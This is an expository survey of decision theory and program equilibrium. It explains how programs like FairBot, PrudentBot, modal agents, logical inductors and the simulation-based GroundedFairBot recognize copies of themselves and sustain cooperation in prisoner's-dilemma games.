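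Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately set aside how the agent finds out what depends on its choice. Their formal version of functional decision theory takes a graph of these dependencies as input, much as causal decision theory takes a graph of causes. They call working out the graph from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The theory thus implies that A_k goes wrong, but it gives no procedure that would have helped A_k. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the theory a promissory note for this reason.

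The agent must also imagine something impossible. If its decision function returns C, it does so by logical necessity, so imagining that it returns D is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. MacAskill argues that if arithmetic were different, the laws of nature would be too, so the nearest such world might contain no atoms and therefore no second player. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false. But they admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* starts from this gap.

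The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent can't instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses C". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, and find that it doesn't help. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts as if that function had behaved differently. To do this, it needs to know which other processes follow its function, and an agent that can't recognize a copy doesn't know that.

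MacAskill also denies that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the foreigners use the sign for negative numbers, as we do, the calculator computes the negative of each sum. If they use it for positive numbers, it does ordinary addition. MacAskill argues that nothing about the machine itself determines which reading is correct.

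This objection is weaker for the programs in a world program. The code that assigns payoffs determines which output counts as cooperation, so "A and B return the same action on every input" is a precise statement that is true or false regardless of what T proves. The objection is stronger when someone has to decide whether a physical machine or a brain is running one of these programs.

### Evidence of similarity

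An agent could also cooperate because it has good evidence that the other player will act as it does. Evidential decision theory recommends this because it evaluates an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action. Douglas Hofstadter called a related idea superrationality and thought the players need only know that they have similar cognitive abilities. Barasz and colleagues call that claim controversial, "to say the least".

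The agent can act on evidence without being certain that the other program is a copy. Suppose that whatever A does, B does the same with probability q. Cooperating is then worth 2q on average and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), so A should cooperate if q is more than 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein use an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Against this opponent, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. An agent that cooperated only with exact copies would defect here and get 0.2 less on average.

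MacAskill defends the importance of evidence with versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm. In one, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. Functional decision theory seems to treat this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, although the usual reasons for taking one box appear to apply just as well. MacAskill adds that a simple physical process can be turned into a sophisticated predictor in tiny steps. At some step the theory's recommendation must change, whereas the strength of the evidence can change gradually.

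The standard objection is that some correlations don't depend on the agent's choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people want to smoke and causes fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while surviving is worth $1,000,000. A simple evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't remove it. More elaborate versions of evidential decision theory avoid this result.

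An agent can do worse by treating a program as a copy only because their past actions match. Let K be the program that always cooperates, and suppose that A has cooperated in every game so far. If A relied only on this record, it would cooperate with K and get 2. It would get 3 by defecting, since K cooperates whatever A does. Matching on a million inputs also doesn't guarantee a match on the next one.

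Even good evidence of similarity may be hard to get. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, says it's hard to tell how similar people are even to their own brothers, but easy to imagine two copies of the same language model playing each other.

### When a match is no reason to identify

*Identity and quining in UDT* argues that an agent can lose by identifying with whatever matches its source code, as well as by missing a copy. In the post's "anti-Newcomb problem", the predictor simulates an updateless agent, regardless of who is actually playing, and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent would take only that box. An updateless player finds its own code in the simulation, concludes that it controls the contents of the box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and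 gets $1,001,000.

The post proposes that an agent should define itself by its origin instead. The agent asks what program its *precursor* (the programmer or program that wrote it) should have written. Because the precursor has no influence on the simulation, it should have written a program that takes both boxes.

One reader objected that a predictor can set the same trap for any decision theory, including the new one. If the predictor simulates an agent that follows the new theory, that agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, although taking only one would apparently have earned it $1,000,000. The author replied that one should judge the theory from the precursor's position. The simulated agent takes both boxes whatever the precursor writes, so the closed box is empty and no successor could get more than $1,000.

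Another reader worried that such agents would no longer cooperate with their copies. The author answered that they would still cooperate if their precursors were in symmetric positions, because what one precursor writes then determines what the other writes. Wei Dai gave the example of a human-built AI and an alien-built AI that meet in space and must each choose whether to build up arms. The outcome would depend on how closely the human and alien designers' choices are linked.

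This moves the original problem to the designers. An agent that can't prove that it and its opponent act alike would now have to establish a connection between the people or programs that wrote them, and it may know far less about those designers. The argument does show that even provably matching code isn't always a good reason to treat another program as oneself.

### Restricting the programs

One way to avoid unprovable sameness is to consider only agents whose behavior a simple logic can describe. Barasz and colleagues call these *modal agents*. Let q be the statement that the opponent cooperates with the agent. A modal agent cooperates exactly when a certain formula is true. The formula may refer to q and to how the opponent acts against simpler modal agents, but each of these statements must appear inside the provability operator □. FairBot's formula is □q. PrudentBot's also requires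 a proof that, if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot.

A program can calculate how any two modal agents play each other. It works through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting □s as true at a level if s is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □s is true there, as in the model in which PA is inconsistent. Level 1 corresponds to the model in which PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. The agents' actions stop changing after finitely many levels, and these final actions are the ones they take.

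| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| DoubleFairBot against itself | C | C | C | C |
| DoubleFairBot against DefectBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DoubleFairBot | C | C | D | D |

DoubleFairBot, which appears in the table, has the formula □□q, so it cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates.

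Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding whether two modal agents are equivalent. Barasz and colleagues show that modal agents' actions against one another depend only on their formulas, and a program can decide whether the logic of provability proves two formulas equivalent. Several programs written in different ways are equivalent to FairBot. Slepnev's puzzle program searches for a proof that the two players act alike, so its formula is □(p ↔ q), where p means that the program cooperates and q means that its opponent does. Another program searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and its formula is □(p → q). A third, based on Payor's lemma, has the formula □(□p → q).

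Replacing p with □q in the second formula gives □(□q → q), which is equivalent to □q by Löb's theorem, so □q is a solution of p ↔ □(p → q). All solutions of such an equation are provably equivalent, by a theorem about provability logic. The other two formulas reduce to □q in a similar way.

This raises the question of whether there is only one FairBot. Consider the agents whose formulas refer only to q and never put one □ inside another. There are four situations to provide for:

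- PA proves only that the opponent cooperates.
- PA proves only that the opponent defects.
- PA proves neither.
- PA is inconsistent and proves both.

An agent that cooperated in the second or third situation would get 0 against some opponent, so an unexploitable agent must defect in both. To cooperate with anyone, it must cooperate in the first. This leaves two candidates, which differ only in what they would do if PA were inconsistent: FairBot would cooperate and the other would defect. Because of this hypothetical defection, PA can't prove that the other agent cooperates with itself, so that agent actually defects against itself. FairBot is therefore the only agent in this group that cooperates with itself and that no opponent can exploit.

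If formulas may nest one □ inside another, there are more such agents, including DoubleFairBot. It also cooperates with itself, and no agent can exploit it if PA is sound. It cooperates under the same circumstances as FairBot, in the sense that a sound PA proves □q exactly when it proves q. But PA can't prove that the two conditions are equivalent, and PrudentBot treats the two agents differently.

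The reason is PrudentBot's test with DefectBot. To cooperate with DoubleFairBot, PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that DoubleFairBot defects against DefectBot. DoubleFairBot does so only if PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. That is equivalent to PA+1 being consistent, and PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against DoubleFairBot, which then defects as well, whereas PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. So FairBot and DoubleFairBot aren't copies after all. When PA can't prove two agents equivalent, an opponent that acts on proofs can treat them differently and so cause them to behave differently.

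Modal agents recognize many of the copies that caused trouble earlier. Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviorally equivalent if, for each opponent, PA proves that they act alike against it, and they show that a modal agent treats behaviorally equivalent opponents alike. A separate proof for each opponent is enough to establish equivalence. The self-referential copy of FairBot, ConsistencyCopy and GoodsteinCopy all meet the condition, because PA can verify the added calculation for each input. A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot therefore also cooperates with these copies of it.

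These guarantees apply only among modal agents. JustBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' examples, cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*, so JustBot and FairBot act alike against every opponent. But a program that compares source code can cooperate with FairBot and defect against everyone else. FairBot gets 2 against this program, while JustBot cooperates and gets 0. No modal agent can exploit JustBot like this. Being a provable copy of a safe program therefore does not protect an agent against opponents that react to its source code.

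### Assigning probabilities

An agent that can't find a proof could estimate the probability that the other program will act the same way. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, as if the agent had already found all the proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it receives more theorems of T.

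Garrabrant and colleagues treat a statement's probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. The inductor's prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They construct an inductor that does this, but it is much too slow for practical use.

Suppose T is PA and the agent wants to know whether ConsistencyCopy acts as A does. For each n, PA proves that they agree on input n, and a program can easily list these statements. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth statement must then approach 1 as n grows. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying contracts on these statements for less than they will pay out, and profit without limit. This holds even if the proofs are so long that the inductor doesn't receive the nth theorem until long after day n. The guarantee doesn't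 specify how soon the probabilities get close to 1.

The claim that the two programs agree on *every* input behaves differently. PA neither proves nor refutes it, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability of such a statement settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. For programs that always halt, and a sound T, there are three cases:

| Are the programs equivalent? | Probability that they agree on input n, on day n | Probability that they always agree, in the long run |
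|---|---|---|
| Yes, and T proves it | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |
| Yes, but T doesn't prove it | approaches 1 | settles between 0 and 1 |
| No | depends on the programs | approaches 0 |

In the limit, the probability is therefore positive for every copy and zero for every impostor, but the agent never reaches the limit. It can't generally tell whether a small probability will stay positive or keep falling to 0. If it could, it could also decide whether any two such programs are equivalent, and no general method can decide that. An agent that judges an opponent's whole policy, like the tolerant CliqueBot, may remain undecided about a true copy forever.

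For a single game, the inductor is more useful. We can rewrite A_k to cooperate if, on day k, the inductor gives a probability of at least 0.9 that A_k and B_k act alike. B_k still searches for short proofs, now about the new A_k. For each k, PA proves that the two act alike, though only with a long proof. The probability is therefore above 0.9 for large k, so both programs cooperate and get 2.

However, someone can build an opponent that depends on the probability instead of the proof. Let the new B_k do the opposite of A_k if the inductor's probability that they act alike is at least 0.9, and the same as A_k otherwise. The statement that A_k and B_k act alike is now true exactly when its probability is below 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability of such a statement approaches the threshold, here 0.9. On days when the probability is at least 0.9, A_k cooperates, B_k defects,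 and A_k gets 0. On other days both defect, and the agent has again failed to recognize a program that acts as it does.

The agent also has to turn these probabilities into a decision. The rule of cooperating when q is more than 3/4 assumes that the opponent is as likely to match a defection as a cooperation. This is false for K, which always cooperates. If A expects to cooperate, it expects to match K, so it cooperates under the rule and confirms its own expectation. A needs to know how likely K is to defect *if A defects*.

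An agent that is certain to cooperate assigns probability 0 to its own defection, so probabilities conditional on its defecting are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein raise this problem for any agent that conditions on its own action. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that they have no formal definition of probabilities conditional on a logically false statement. Barasz and colleagues list replacing provability with probabilities as an open problem.

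### Running the opponent

A third approach is to run the opponent and copy what it does. Two programs that each ran the other would never finish, but a small amount of chance solves this problem. Oesterheld proposed the following program in 2019:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return what opponent does against GroundedFairBot
```

When the program plays itself, the first player usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first again, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of stopping the chain by cooperating, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run makes the same move. If ε is 0.01, the chain takes 99 simulations on average.

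The chance ε of unconditional cooperation must be at most 1/2, or defecting would do better than cooperating. A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε, while cooperating gets 2.

GroundedFairBot can cooperate with a copy without determining that it is one or proving anything about it. It cooperates with a copy that contains a self-referential test, just as it does with itself, because it runs the test. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, emphasize that such a program treats two opponents the same if they act the same. They add that it can play against programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything.

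GroundedFairBot also cooperates with agents that rely on proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows this for FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, GroundedFairBot cooperates too, whether or not it runs FairBot first. If PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. So PA proves that if PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, then GroundedFairBot cooperates, and by Löb's theorem it does. PA can handle the random choice as a string of random bits, with one case for strings that trigger unconditional cooperation and another for those that don't.

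GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot, which requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, would defect against GroundedFairBot. Oesterheld therefore considers a version that only requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with GroundedFairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these programs.

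Running the opponent has several drawbacks. GroundedFairBot gets 0 against DefectBot with probability ε, whereas a FairBot with a sound theory never does. Like FairBot, it cooperates with programs that would cooperate anyway, and so forgoes an extra point. It can finish simulating GoodsteinCopy only on the smallest inputs, and it can't run an opponent that uses a halting oracle unless it has one too.

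With three or more players, the simulations may never end. If each program runs two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program read a list of random numbers and count how many come before the first one below ε. This count is the program's time step. At step 0 the program acts immediately, and at any later step it runs all the programs with the beginning of the list removed, which puts them at earlier steps. The simulations then resemble a repeated game, in which each player responds to what the others did before. If the programs store their results to avoid repeating simulations, the average running time is finite.

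How much cooperation simulation can support depends on whether the programs see the same random numbers. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs that compare source code can stabilize any payoffs the players can reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least the minimum it can't be stopped from getting. Cooper and colleagues show that with a shared random list, simulation-based programs can stabilize essentially all of these payoffs, provided each player gets strictly more than that minimum.

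In this setting, however, their programs don't quite treat all equivalent opponents alike. They need to penalize opponents whose actions depend on private random numbers. By Rice's theorem, no program can always determine whether an action depends on such numbers, so their programs check whether the opponent *reads* them instead. They therefore also penalize opponents that read the numbers but ignore them.

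Without shared random numbers, agents cannot achieve some forms of cooperation. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Nobody can punish the first pirate by defecting, because the rules pay up to two defectors, starting with the first pirate. The only effective punishment is for both of the others to hire lawyers.

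Let t be the last time step that the first pirate's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose the program defects only from step t on. The others notice the defection only if they are at a later step, so the threat of lawyers deters the first pirate only if the second reaches step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then the second pirate could defect from step t + 1 on, and to deter this, the first pirate would have to reach a still later step with probability at least 3/4. This is impossible because t is the last step the first pirate reaches with that probability. Programs that only run one another therefore cannot keep all three pirates cooperating, although programs that compare source code can.

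Programs that compare source code are still fragile. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says that robustness against small changes of wording is an intuitive goal that the field has not formally defined. It is hard to define partly because, as Filan points out, two programs can look like versions of the same program and still act differently. One player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Each cooperates only with its own text, so they are not copies of each other.
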